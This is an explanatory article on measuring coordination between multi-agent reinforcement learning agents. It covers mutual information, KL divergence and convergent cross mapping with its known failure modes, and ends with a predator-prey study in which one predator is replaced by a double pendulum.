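# Measuring coordination between learning agents with information theory

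## Coordination, dependence and the information measures used

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called *agents*, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At every time step, an agent gets an observation (in a video game, whatever is within sight of the unit it controls), picks an action, and receives a numerical *reward*. In cooperative problems, all the agents receive the same reward. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it has observed. Policies are usually probabilistic, so an agent might go left with probability 0.7 when it has a particular view of the board. Learning means adjusting the policies to increase the reward. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a battle or a shift in a kitchen. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, and its *trajectory* is the record of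 its states and actions.

Cooperative agents mostly learn under an arrangement with a clumsy name, centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach. While training lasts, the learning algorithm may use everything: every agent's observations and actions, even the true state of the environment. Many methods feed this to a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward a joint action will lead to, and correct the policies by its estimates. After training the critic drops out, and each agent acts on its own observations alone. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes the finished team's policy as a product:

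$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid\mathbf{h})=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history (its observations and actions so far), and $a_i$ is its next action. Given the histories, each agent samples its action independently. If two agents' simultaneous actions vary together, the dependence must come from their histories or from an extra input that a designer gave them both.

### High reward from agents that ignore one another

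Coordination, in the broad sense, means that agents' actions fit together, however that comes about. Return is a poor guide to it. The most direct evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 small battles in which each agent controls one army unit, and for years the most popular test of cooperative learning. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could observe only the time step and their own identity number, not their enemies or allies. On several battles these agents did as well as agents with normal observations, and the approach failed to produce a good policy at all on only four. The battles start the same way every time and unfold with little randomness, so agents can often succeed by memorising a sequence of actions.

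Such agents cannot respond to one another, but training has made their scripts fit together. Whether this counts as coordination depends on the definition. *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde et al., 2019) defines coordination as one agent's behaviour being informed by another's, and by that definition the blind teams do not coordinate.

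Agents can also earn the same return while interacting very different amounts. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare onion soup. They counted how often one cook's action made possible a useful later action by the other, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the partner to put in the pot. When agents played with copies of themselves in a kitchen where either cook could do the whole job alone, two training methods both earned a reward of 120, but one averaged 10.23 of these hand-overs and the other 1.82. In teams of one agent and one human, reward correlated strongly with the count (0.81) where the layout forced the cooks to cooperate, but only weakly (0.19) where cooperation was optional. So reward is a fair proxy for cooperation in tasks that nobody can do alone, but most papers assume it is one more generally.

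In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) found the same thing at a larger scale. Their agents choose tasks scattered over a grid, and when two agents pick the same task, the one further away loses its turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between training methods, the returns were within 1% of each other, and in 38 of those 121, the number of lost turns differed at least twofold.

Some work still uses success as the definition. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, scores coordination by the share of episodes in which every agent reaches a common goal square. The share was high only on small, thinly populated grids. The sparsest of these holds two agents on 64 squares, and each could walk to the goal without taking any notice of the other. (An early experiment with simulated predators, which also measured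 the coupling between them, found that reward and coupling came apart.)

Counting onions or lost turns can measure coordination, but somebody has to decide what to count for each environment. Information-theoretic quantities need only the probabilities of actions, so the same ones apply to cooks and army units. Their drawback is that they measure statistical dependence, which can arise in several ways.

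### Where dependence comes from

Two agents' actions are dependent when knowing one changes the odds of the other. For example, two warehouse robots may each turn left or right at a junction. If the second robot sees the first go left and goes right to avoid it, its action is a *response* to the first robot's. If both robots see a fallen shelf on the right and turn left, the shelf is a *common cause*, and their actions would match just as well if neither could see the other. One robot affects the other only when there is a response.

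A *shared random signal*, such as a coin toss that both agents see and act on, is formally a common cause too, but it contains no information about the environment. It can still raise the agents' payoff. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) describes a game in which two team-mates and an opponent each choose left or right without seeing the others' choices. The team-mates' expected payoff is $K/4$, where $K$ is the prize, if they randomise separately, and $K/2$ if a signal sends both left or both right at random. Always going left together would not work as well, because an opponent who knew they did this could exploit it.

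That habit is an example of a *fixed convention*, a pattern that training or design has built into the policies. Statistical measures can miss such conventions. Suppose both robots turn left on odd-numbered steps and right on even ones. If we pool the steps of a long trajectory, their actions match perfectly and are strongly dependent. At any given step, though, both actions are certain, so there is no dependence. If both robots always turn left, there is no dependence even when the steps are pooled. The StarCraft scripts can also be conventions of this kind, in which the agents' actions fit together closely but, at a given step, one agent's action need not give any information about another's.

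An *intervention* distinguishes response from other sources of dependence. The experimenter sets the first robot's action from outside, overriding its policy, and checks whether the second robot changes what it does. If the dependence comes from a common cause, a shared signal or a convention, the second robot will act as before.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The basic quantity is *entropy*, the uncertainty of a variable $X$ in bits:

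$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. For a variable with two outcomes, of probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, the usual shorthand is $h(q)$. *Mutual information* is the average drop in the uncertainty of one variable on learning another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either one.

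Take two agents. Agent 1 tosses a fair coin at each step, and its action is the result. One step later agent 2 copies that result with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. The joint probabilities are:

| | Agent 2 plays heads | Agent 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 played heads | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent 1 played tails | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Agent 2 plays heads half the time overall, so its action has an entropy of 1 bit. For an observer who knows agent 1's toss, agent 2's action is a 90:10 gamble, with entropy

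$$h(0.1)=-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.33+0.14=0.47$$

The mutual information is therefore $1-0.47=0.53$ bits. Summing over the table gives the same result, $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2\approx 0.76-0.23=0.53$. Perfect copying would give 1 bit, and guessing would give 0.

The figure of 0.53 bits comes from comparing agent 2's action with agent 1's toss one step earlier. Agent 2's action at step 5 copies the toss from step 4 and is independent of the toss at step 5, so the mutual information between simultaneous actions is exactly zero. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the formula gives 0.53 bits whichever agent is listed first, and only the time lag suggests who copied whom.

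*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution $p$ departs from another, $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. After agent 1 tosses heads, agent 2's distribution is (0.9, 0.1), compared with (0.5, 0.5) on average. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.53 bits, which matches the mutual information because mutual information is the average of these divergences over agent 1's outcomes. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.74 bits.

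The last of the four quantities, *conditional mutual information*, is what remains once a third variable $Z$ is known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

The same 0.53 bits can arise when neither agent affects the other. Suppose that, instead of agent 2 copying agent 1, both agents follow a lamp that shows heads or tails at random. Agent 1 always plays what the lamp shows, and agent 2 plays it one step later but gets it wrong one time in ten. Every number in the table stays the same, but conditioning on the lamp reduces the 0.53 bits to zero. An intervention also distinguishes the two teams. If agent 1 is forced to play heads, the copier follows nine times in ten, while the lamp reader still plays heads half the time. These checks can be done by hand in toy teams this small, six of which are used later to compare the measures, but in a trained system nobody may know that a common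 cause like the lamp exists.

Conditioning can also reveal dependence that mutual information alone misses. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes a game whose payoffs change at random every round. Agent 1 truthfully announces its move, and agent 2 picks the best reply. Because the best reply to the same announcement varies with the payoffs, the mutual information between message and reply is zero when computed across all rounds. The dependence appears only when the payoffs are held fixed.

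Estimates of these measures from limited trajectory data tend to be too high. If two unrelated coins are tossed ten times each, the estimated mutual information averages about 0.08 bits, although the true value is zero. To account for this, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, shuffle each agent's actions within an episode, which breaks any link between agents, and recompute the measure on the shuffled data. In 24 of 37 benchmark scenarios, they found dependence between simultaneous actions beyond what the agents' current observations explained. In 30, they found that one agent's past helped to predict another's present action beyond what the second agent's own past explained. Ten scenarios showed this lagged dependence but not the simultaneous kind. These counts are probably too high, because a score only had to exceed the average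 of the shuffled scores, which would happen by chance about half the time, and a scenario counted if any agent passed under any of the training set-ups. Tessera and colleagues also warn that the measures detect dependence regardless of its cause.

### Scoring a team and training one

A measure of this sort has two uses. One is to score agents after training, to find out what they learned. The other is to make it part of what they learn from, typically by adding it to the return with a weight $\alpha$:

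$$J=\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]+\alpha\, I(A_1;A_2)$$

*A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes an objective of this form and argues that agents can act together more easily when they are less uncertain about each other's actions.

Coordination scores and task outcomes, such as return, need to be interpreted together. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages carried information about the sender's next move, but the other agents ignored them. A measure of the dependence between messages and the sender's actions would therefore have indicated communication where there was none. Simpler measures, such as how often robots block each other, can also mislead. In a simulated warehouse, Cardei and colleagues found one team whose robots almost never blocked each other but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Another team made 2.7, with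 about fourteen times the rate of blocked moves.

Mutual information is a flawed objective because it cannot exceed the entropy of the actions, so agents must behave unpredictably to increase it above zero. Suppose two agents receive a reward of 1 per step for standing still together and nothing for moving. The best team stands still and has zero mutual information. A team that hops left or right at random, in unison, gets no reward but has one bit of mutual information per step, so it scores higher on the combined objective when $\alpha$ is above 1. In practice the failure is usually less extreme, and the agents settle on the wrong joint behaviour. *PMIC* (2022) reports a small rescue game in which methods that maximise the correlation between agents tended to get stuck on inferior rescues, some of which had higher correlation than the best one.

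Roy and colleagues tried an objective closely related to mutual information. They trained each agent to predict its team-mates' actions and to act as its team-mates predicted. Return rose from 159 to 216 on a task of spreading out over landmarks, but fell from 18.1 to 8.8 on a task in which two agents tied together each had their own landmark to reach. Being predictable is a handicap when agents' interests partly conflict, and Roy and colleagues note that agents can be coordinated "in an unproductive manner".

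Training agents on these measures can still be useful. *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (2020) reports that agents trained with a mutual information term beat a baseline without it on every index in a commons game, where players share a resource that they can exhaust. Biswas and colleagues added their count of hand-overs to the reward in Overcooked, and hand-overs rose with no visible drop in soup production. But once a team has trained on a measure, a high value is weak evidence of anything else, since the agents had a reason to raise it in whatever way was easiest. Cardei and colleagues argue for keeping training objectives separate from diagnostics for a related reason. When they penalised agents for losing their turn to a team-mate, the rate of clashes fell by 4% to 22%, depending on the training method, but task return changed by less than 0.4%.

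## Convergent cross mapping: testing whether one trajectory drives another

An intervention shows which agents respond to which, but it requires control over the agents, and sometimes we only have a recording. Ecologists often face this problem because they can't, for example, change the temperature of the Pacific to see how sardines respond. Sugihara, May and colleagues proposed convergent cross mapping (CCM) for such cases in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012). CCM takes two time series, $X$ and $Y$, and tests whether $X$ *drives* $Y$, meaning that the rule for the next value of $Y$ depends on the current value of $X$.

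Their main example is a pair of simulated species whose numbers follow coupled *logistic maps*, a textbook model of populations that grow when they are small and shrink when they are crowded:

$$X(t+1)=3.8\,X(t)\,[1-X(t)]-0.02\,X(t)\,Y(t)$$

$$Y(t+1)=3.5\,Y(t)\,[1-Y(t)]-0.1\,X(t)\,Y(t)$$

The last coefficient in each line is the coupling, so $X$ affects $Y$ more strongly than $Y$ affects $X$. The system is deterministic but chaotic. The two populations rise and fall together for a while, then move in opposite directions, then seem unrelated. Their correlation over 1,000 steps is 0.0054, so anyone who looked only at correlation would conclude that the species don't interact. Mutual information might detect the dependence, but it is symmetric, so it can't show the direction of influence.

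### Recovering the driver from the series it drives

CCM works backwards from what most people expect. To test whether $X$ drives $Y$, one looks for $X$ in the history of $Y$. The reason is easiest to see in an example from the *Supplementary Materials for Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012), here with the influence of $Y$ on $X$ set to zero:

$$X(t+1)=3.9\,X(t)\,[1-X(t)]$$

$$Y(t+1)=3.7\,Y(t)\,[1-Y(t)-0.2\,X(t)]$$

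Suppose $Y$ goes from 0.4 to 0.74. The only unknown in the second equation is then $X$, which must be 0.5 at the first of the two steps. The first equation then gives $X=0.975$ at the second step. Two successive values of $Y$ are therefore enough to calculate the current $X$. We cannot recover $Y$ from $X$ in the same way, because $Y$ does not appear in the equation for $X$, so the record of $X$ would be the same whatever $Y$ had done. In the ecologists' version, one can infer past weather from fish numbers but not fish numbers from a weather record.

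With real data nobody has the equations. What makes the method possible anyway is a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1981. Picture the full state of a system as a point, with one coordinate for each variable. As time passes, the point settles onto a shape called the *attractor*. An observer who can measure only $Y$ can still build a point for each time step out of present and past values of $Y$:

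$$\mathbf{y}(t)=\big(Y(t),\,Y(t-\tau),\,\dots,\,Y(t-(E-1)\tau)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lag between successive values, and $E$, the *embedding dimension*, is the number of values in each point. Takens showed that, if the system is deterministic and $E$ is large enough ($2d+1$ suffices for an attractor of dimension $d$), these points generally form a distorted copy of the attractor. Each point in the copy matches exactly one state of the whole system, and neighbouring points match neighbouring states. Sugihara and colleagues call this copy a *shadow manifold*.

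If $X$ drives $Y$, $X$ is part of the system that the shadow of $Y$ copies, so each point on that shadow corresponds to one value of $X$. If $Y$ has no effect on $X$, the shadow of $X$ copies only the dynamics of $X$, so many values of $Y$ can correspond to the same point on it.

### The algorithm

To test whether $X$ drives $Y$, CCM estimates $X$ from $Y$ as follows.

1. Turn the series $Y$ into delay vectors $\mathbf{y}(t)$, with a chosen $E$ and $\tau$. The vectors available for comparison are the *library*, and $L$ is its size.
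2. For a given time $t$, find the $E+1$ library vectors closest to $\mathbf{y}(t)$, leaving out $\mathbf{y}(t)$ itself. Call their times $t_1,\dots,t_{E+1}$, from nearest to furthest. ($E+1$ is the smallest number of points that can surround a point in $E$ dimensions.)
3. Give each neighbour a weight that falls off exponentially with its distance $d$ from $\mathbf{y}(t)$:

$$u_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d[\mathbf{y}(t),\mathbf{y}(t_i)]}{d[\mathbf{y}(t),\mathbf{y}(t_1)]}\right),\qquad w_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

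4. Look up what $X$ was at those same times, and take the weighted average as the estimate:

$$\hat X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{E+1} w_i\,X(t_i)$$

5. Do this for many values of $t$, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the estimates and the true values of $X$.
6. Repeat with larger and larger libraries, and plot $\rho$ against $L$.

For example, suppose $E=2$ and the three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If $X$ was 0.50, 0.52 and 0.46 at those three times, the estimate is 0.50.

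The last step is to check for convergence. With more data, the shadow manifold fills in, the nearest neighbours get closer, and the estimates improve. If two series are merely correlated, one can still partly predict the other, but the predictions soon stop improving. Sugihara and colleagues therefore require $\rho$ to be above zero and to rise with $L$ towards a plateau. Weak coupling slows the rise, because only very close neighbours can reveal a weak influence.

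In the two-species example, both estimates converge, but the estimate of $X$ from the history of $Y$ converges faster than the reverse, as expected from the coefficients. The difference is larger when only one species influences the other. McCracken and Weigel (2014), in *Convergent Cross-Mapping and Pairwise Asymmetric Inference*, reproduced the original calculation on 1,000 points, with growth coefficients of 3.7, a coupling of 0.32 from $X$ to $Y$, and no coupling from $Y$ to $X$. The squared correlation was 0.97 for $X$ estimated from $Y$ and 0.11 for $Y$ estimated from $X$.

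CCM produces a correlation coefficient, $\rho$, not a quantity in bits, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the entropy of an agent's actions or added to a mutual information. Nor does $\rho$ measure the size of an effect, since it also depends on the noise and the amount of data. *Causalized convergent cross-mapping and its approximate equivalence with directed information* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) relates a modified CCM to a measure of the information flowing from one series to another.

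### Sardines, anchovies and Granger causality

In twentieth-century California, sardine catches tended to be high when anchovy catches were low, and vice versa. Some biologists thought the two species competed. Others thought they reacted differently to the same changes in the ocean, which would make the ocean a common cause.

Sugihara and colleagues applied CCM, with $E=3$, to catches from 1928 to 2006 and to sea surface temperatures from two piers. Neither fish gave a significant estimate of the other. Both gave converging estimates of the temperature, but the temperature gave no estimate of either fish, as expected, since the fish do not affect ocean temperature. They concluded that the species do not interact and that temperature, or something it stands in for, weakly drives both. Surveys of fish eggs and larvae, which do not depend on fishing, gave similar results.

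The conclusion about temperature is more convincing than the one about the two species. The correlations are modest (none exceeds 0.4) and the series have fewer than 80 points, so a weak interaction between sardines and anchovies could easily go undetected.

The established alternative was *Granger causality*, from economics. $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if forecasts of $Y$ get worse when the history of $X$ is left out. Granger's test uses the cause to help forecast the effect, while CCM reconstructs the cause from the effect. Granger's test only works if the history of $X$ contains information that the rest of the data does not, a condition called *separability*. The one-way example above violates this condition. Two values of $Y$ are enough to determine $X$, so the history of $Y$ already gives a perfect forecast. Adding the history of $X$ cannot improve it, and the test fails to detect the influence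 of $X$ on $Y$.

In practice the contrast is less stark. Sugihara and colleagues ran four versions of Granger's test on their two species. With 300 time steps, all four got the links wrong. With 3,000, three got them right, presumably because the forecasting models were too simple to use all the information in the history of $Y$. On the fish data, one version indicated that sardines drive sea temperature, and the others found no links.

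Sugihara and colleagues present the two methods as complementary, with Granger's for mainly random systems and CCM for mainly deterministic ones. This distinction matters a good deal for agents with probabilistic policies. Transfer entropy, which a later section covers along with the influence between agents' actions, expresses Granger's idea in bits.

### Where the method goes wrong

Sugihara and colleagues pointed out the problem of synchrony. If $X$ drives $Y$ strongly enough, $Y$ stops having dynamics of its own and follows $X$. The history of $X$ then determines $Y$, so the cross map converges in both directions even though only $X$ influences $Y$.

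Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring causality from noisy time series data*, looked at how this happens as the coupling grows. They used two logistic maps in which $X$ drives $Y$ and $Y$ has no effect on $X$, so that the right answer is the same in every row:

| Coupling from $X$ to $Y$ | $X$ estimated from $Y$ | $Y$ estimated from $X$ | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Converges to 0.89 | Hovers around 0.36 | $X$ drives $Y$ (correct) |
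| 0.2 | Near 1 almost at once | Near 1 almost at once, and higher on short series | Each drives the other, or $Y$ drives $X$ |
| 0.5 | Converges to 0.96 | Converges to 0.43 | Each drives the other |
| 2.0 | Very high throughout | Fluctuates around 0.8 | Each drives the other |

The failures at coupling strengths 0.5 and 2.0 occur because the two series start to synchronise. The failure at 0.2 is more surprising, because the coupling is weaker there. At that strength $Y$ becomes almost periodic and its values fall into a few narrow bands, so knowing roughly where one series is in its cycle is enough to estimate the other. Mønster and colleagues found the same behaviour across a region of parameters.

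Periodicity is also behind the best-known counterexample, which has no noise in it at all. McCracken and Weigel simulated a circuit in which a voltage $V(t)=\sin(\Omega t)$ pushes a current $I$ through a resistor and an inductor:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=0.1\,V-0.5\,I$$

Changing the voltage changes the current, so voltage is the driver. McCracken and Weigel computed $\rho^2$ in both directions and took the larger value to indicate the driver. As they varied the frequency $\Omega$ between 0.01 and 2, the inferred driver switched between voltage and current, with embedding dimensions of 2, 3 and 4 alike.

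This happens because, once the circuit has settled, the current is a sine wave like the voltage, only shifted and rescaled. Two nearby values of either wave determine the position in the cycle and therefore the value of the other wave, so both cross maps are nearly perfect and the small difference between them means very little. The circuit can fairly be considered outside CCM's scope. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* (Suzuki, Yamamichi and colleagues, 2026) lists a chaotic attractor among the method's requirements, because a periodic system retraces the same loop and more data adds nothing. But if CCM cannot handle a voltage driving a current, it is not a general test for driving, and people with real data often do not know whether their system is chaotic.

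Noise has a more predictable effect. When Mønster and colleagues added random shocks to $Y$, the plateau of $\rho$ fell roughly in a straight line as the noise grew, until it was so low that the two directions looked alike. The speed of convergence was less affected than the plateau. In a simpler system, where $Y$ is a noisy, delayed copy of a sine wave $X$, McCracken and Weigel found that the inferred direction could reverse depending on the strength of the signal and of the noise. Ding and Toulis (2020), in *Dynamical Systems Theory for Causal Inference with Application to Synthetic Control Methods*, derived the scores mathematically for a random system in which $X$ drives $Y$, and also note that very strong coupling can sometimes give the wrong direction.

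Measurement noise blurs the attractor, whereas randomness in the dynamics violates Takens' theorem's assumption that the system is deterministic. If chance affects the next state, a history of $Y$ no longer matches a single state of the system. Ohkubo (2026), in *Delay-coordinate reconstruction and conditional-moment causal diagnostics in stochastic systems*, says that random dynamics generally violate the assumptions of standard CCM.

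Common drivers are a more disputed case. Sugihara and colleagues simulated two fish populations that share a randomly varying environment but do not interact. The populations were correlated, and CCM correctly showed no convergence between them. But the environment in that simulation only weakly affects the populations, which have strong dynamics of their own. If a common driver dominates both series, each is nearly a function of the driver, so the history of one can be used to estimate the driver and, through it, the other. This is the same problem as synchrony, except that both series follow a third. *Causal Dynamic Resonance* (2025) states that causality measures typically fail for systems that are synchronised or come from a common process. *Bivariate partial mapping for detecting causality in complex non-autonomous system* (2026) notes that Takens' theorem does not cover systems under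 changing outside influence, which can act like a hidden common cause.

CCM also finds indirect links. If $X$ drives $Y$ and $Y$ drives $Z$, the history of $Z$ contains traces of $X$, so the test indicates that $X$ drives $Z$. $X$ does affect $Z$ through $Y$, but in a team of agents this result would not show who is responding directly to whom.

CCM also requires a choice of $E$ and $\tau$. If the lag is too short, successive values are nearly equal and the shadow manifold collapses towards a line. If it is too long, the values are almost unrelated. Duan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping*, call the choice of lag an open problem. The usual method is to take the first lag at which the mutual information between the series and its delayed copy stops falling, which they describe as unreliable. They also show that CCM can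 fail on symmetric attractors. If an attractor has two symmetric wings, like a butterfly's, a variable that takes the same values on both does not determine which wing the system is on. CCM can then mistake a two-way influence for a one-way one, even with clean data and good settings.

Part of the controversy is about the word "cause". In *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, Yuan and Shou (2022) say that $X$ causes $Y$ if disturbing $X$ from outside can change $Y$. They point out that in the study of nonlinear dynamics, the word sometimes means that two trajectories share certain geometric properties. CCM tests for those properties, and inferring from them that a disturbance would have an effect requires all the assumptions above. Yuan and Shou warn that "model-free" methods like CCM still rest on assumptions.

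### Remedies, old and new

The simplest safeguard is to compare the score with scores from *surrogate data*, artificial series that keep some features of the original, such as its rhythms, but have no link to the other series. Sugihara and colleagues did this for a pair of chaotic maps with one-way coupling. The correct direction gave $\rho=0.81$, higher than the scores of at least 99% of 1,000 surrogates, and the other direction gave a slightly negative value. Surrogates guard against mistaking shared rhythms or chance for a link, but not against synchrony or a common driver, which create real dependence between the series.

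In time-delayed CCM, Ye, Deyle and colleagues (2015, *Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping*) repeat the cross map with one series shifted forwards or backwards in time. A cause comes before its effect, so if $X$ drives $Y$, the history of $Y$ should be best at recovering *past* values of $X$. If $X$ only appears to respond to $Y$ because the two are synchronised, the history of $X$ will be best at recovering *future* values of $Y$. Ye and colleagues report that the delays can distinguish synchrony from two-way influence, and direct links from chains of influence, in simulations, a laboratory culture of predators and prey, and records from an Antarctic ice core.

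*Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) applies the time-delayed version to choose which measurements from an industrial process to use for prediction. It accepts a causal link when the converged score exceeds a preset threshold. A fixed threshold looks risky given the results above, since noise lowers the score of real links and synchrony raises the score of false ones.

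Mønster and colleagues suggest checking the shape of the convergence. They fit the curve

$$\rho(L)=\alpha e^{-\gamma L}+\rho_\infty$$

where $\rho_\infty$ is the plateau and $\gamma$ the speed of approach, and they treat a bad fit as a sign that CCM does not apply. The check catches the failures at couplings of 0.2 and 2.0. It does not catch the one at 0.5, where the false link converges quite respectably.

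McCracken and Weigel's remedy, *pairwise asymmetric inference*, estimates each series from its own history plus one value of the other, and treats the series it estimates better as the driver. In the circuit and sine-wave examples, it identified the expected driver at every setting they tried. But the result can depend on a tiny difference, about 0.0003 in the one-way logistic example. The method also doesn't correct for how well each series can be estimated from its own history alone, and in that example the two series differed by 0.0015 on this measure.

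Recent work mostly addresses the failure of one assumption at a time. For symmetric attractors, Duan and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to separate the overlapping halves, which restores the two-way link in their simulated examples. The bivariate partial mapping method treats the outside influence as part of the system, then corrects for how this changes the causal links. *Causal Dynamic Resonance*, which builds on a measure other than CCM, adds white noise to the recorded signals and measures how the scores change. The score of a true link generally falls as the noise varies, while the score of a false one first rises and then falls.

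Ohkubo's repair is the most relevant to agents that act at random. Since a history of $Y$ no longer fixes $X$, the best one can hope to recover is the average of $X$ given that history:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X_{t-\ell}\mid Y_t,Y_{t-1},\dots,Y_{t-E+1}\big]$$

with $\ell$ a time shift. An average can miss things, as one of Ohkubo's simulated systems illustrates. There, $X$ changes how erratic the next value of $Y$ is but leaves its mean alone, so a test that only forecasts the mean of $Y$ would find no influence. (An agent that dithers when a team-mate comes near would be a case of this.) Ohkubo presents the work as a reinterpretation and says that a practical method needs more statistical development.

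CCM still relies only on observational data. *Towards Causality-Aware Modeling for Multimodal Brain-Muscle Interactions* (Abbas, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists among its limits the lack of uncertainty estimates and of any way to reason about interventions. The paper combines CCM with a *dynamic Bayesian network*, which models how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another over time. On brain and muscle recordings from 28 children, a score for the consistency of predictions rose from 0.63 with standard CCM to 0.80 with the hybrid. The true causal links in those recordings are unknown, so the gain is in prediction and not necessarily in identifying the direction of causation.

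### Trajectories of learned policies

Trained agents are close to a worst case for CCM, partly because their policies are often random. In the copying team from the previous section, agent 1 tosses a fair coin at every step and agent 2 copies the toss one step later, with one error in ten. With $E=2$, agent 1's recent history includes the toss that agent 2 is copying now, so it can be used to estimate agent 2's current action quite well (the correlation is about 0.73 when the three neighbours have equal weights). Agent 2's history contains nothing about agent 1's current toss, so the correlation in that direction is zero. CCM would therefore wrongly identify agent 2, the copier, as the driver of agent 1.

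Requiring convergence would prevent that mistake, because the 0.73 appears after a few dozen steps and never improves. Shifting the series by one step, as in time-delayed CCM, even gives the right direction. But neither helps with the other team from that example, in which both agents follow a lamp. Its trajectories have exactly the same statistics as the copying team's, so CCM and any other method that uses only those trajectories must give both teams the same scores.

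The second difficulty is synchrony. Good teams often move in step, and the more tightly they do so, the harder it is for CCM to tell which agent is leading, or to tell a leader and follower from two agents running the same script. The third is that team-mates often have the same target. If several agents chase one moving object, as the predators in the next section do, each agent's path may be largely a function of the object's path. One agent's history can then be used to estimate another's even if neither reacts to the other. Including the target's trajectory in the analysis can partly address this. *Partial cross mapping*, which Suzuki and colleagues describe as a way to separate direct from indirect links, does something similar using the formula for partial correlation, but it can only account for shared influences that have been recorded.

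The data can also cause some smaller problems. A library drawn from the training period mixes many policies, which breaks the assumption of a single unchanging system, so it is better to freeze the policies before collecting the data. A delay vector that spans an episode restart joins two unrelated situations. Positions and speeds suit the method better than discrete actions like "left" and "right", which take so few values that many histories are identical. The distance between identical histories is zero, so the formula for the weights divides by zero unless one adds a small constant to the denominator, as Mønster and colleagues did.

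A high cross-map score between trained agents is therefore a reason to look further, but a low score does not rule out a response, because random actions may have hidden it. Ecologists accept this ambiguity because they cannot restart an ecosystem like the Pacific and change one variable. With simulated agents, a researcher who has the policies can usually restart the episode from the same state, change one agent's action, and see how the others respond.

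## Three predators and a prey: high reward without measured coupling

The US Army Research Laboratory borrowed CCM from ecology to find out whether trained agents work with their partners. In *Strategic Maneuver and Disruption with Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022) complain that "coordination" often just means that a group succeeded at a cooperative task. They warn that an agent that simply acts optimally could cause catastrophic battlefield losses if the mission changes unexpectedly.

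*Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (Barton, Waytowich and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a simulated hunt. Three identical predators chase one prey around a bounded two-dimensional arena. The prey's maximum acceleration is 33% higher than a predator's and its top speed is 25% higher, so a predator hunting alone will rarely catch it. When any predator touches the prey, all three receive the same fixed reward and the prey receives a punishment.

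The experiment compared three kinds of predator. *Chasers* accelerate as hard as they can towards the prey's current position and ignore one another. *Spring* predators also head for the prey, but simulated springs connect them, so each one's movement depends on where the others are and how they are moving. The third kind learned with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which follows the usual pattern of centralised training with decentralised execution and has a separate critic for each agent. Training adjusts each policy towards actions to which its critic assigns higher values.

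The prey learned by MADDPG in all three conditions. Training lasted 100,000 episodes of 25 time steps each. Barton and colleagues then switched learning off and recorded ten episodes of 2,000 steps for each kind of predator:

| Predators | Mean reward per episode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 1.85 | 0.66 |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 |
| Learned (MADDPG) | 13.70 | 2.57 |

The paper labels these rewards "log scaled", but it also reports that the learned predators earned roughly an order of magnitude more. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between 1.85 and 13.70 would mean a ratio at least in the thousands. If the figures are ordinary averages, the learned predators earned 7.4 times the Chasers' reward and 3.2 times the Springs'. The label is therefore probably a mistake, though the ranking is the same with or without it.

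### Replacing one predator with a double pendulum

Barton and colleagues define collaboration as the causal influence between predators that CCM measures from their positions over time. But the prey is a common cause of the predators' movements, so CCM may indicate an influence between two Chasers that are merely following the same prey.

To get around this, the researchers stopped one predator from pursuing the prey during the test episodes and made it move like a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. If the other two predators still changed their movements in response to it, their trajectories should contain traces of the pendulum's motion, and a shared interest in the prey could not explain those traces.

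The double pendulum suited CCM well because its motion is deterministic but chaotic, as the method requires. The other predators also cannot affect the pendulum, so influence can run only from it to them, which removes the usual uncertainty about which series drives which.

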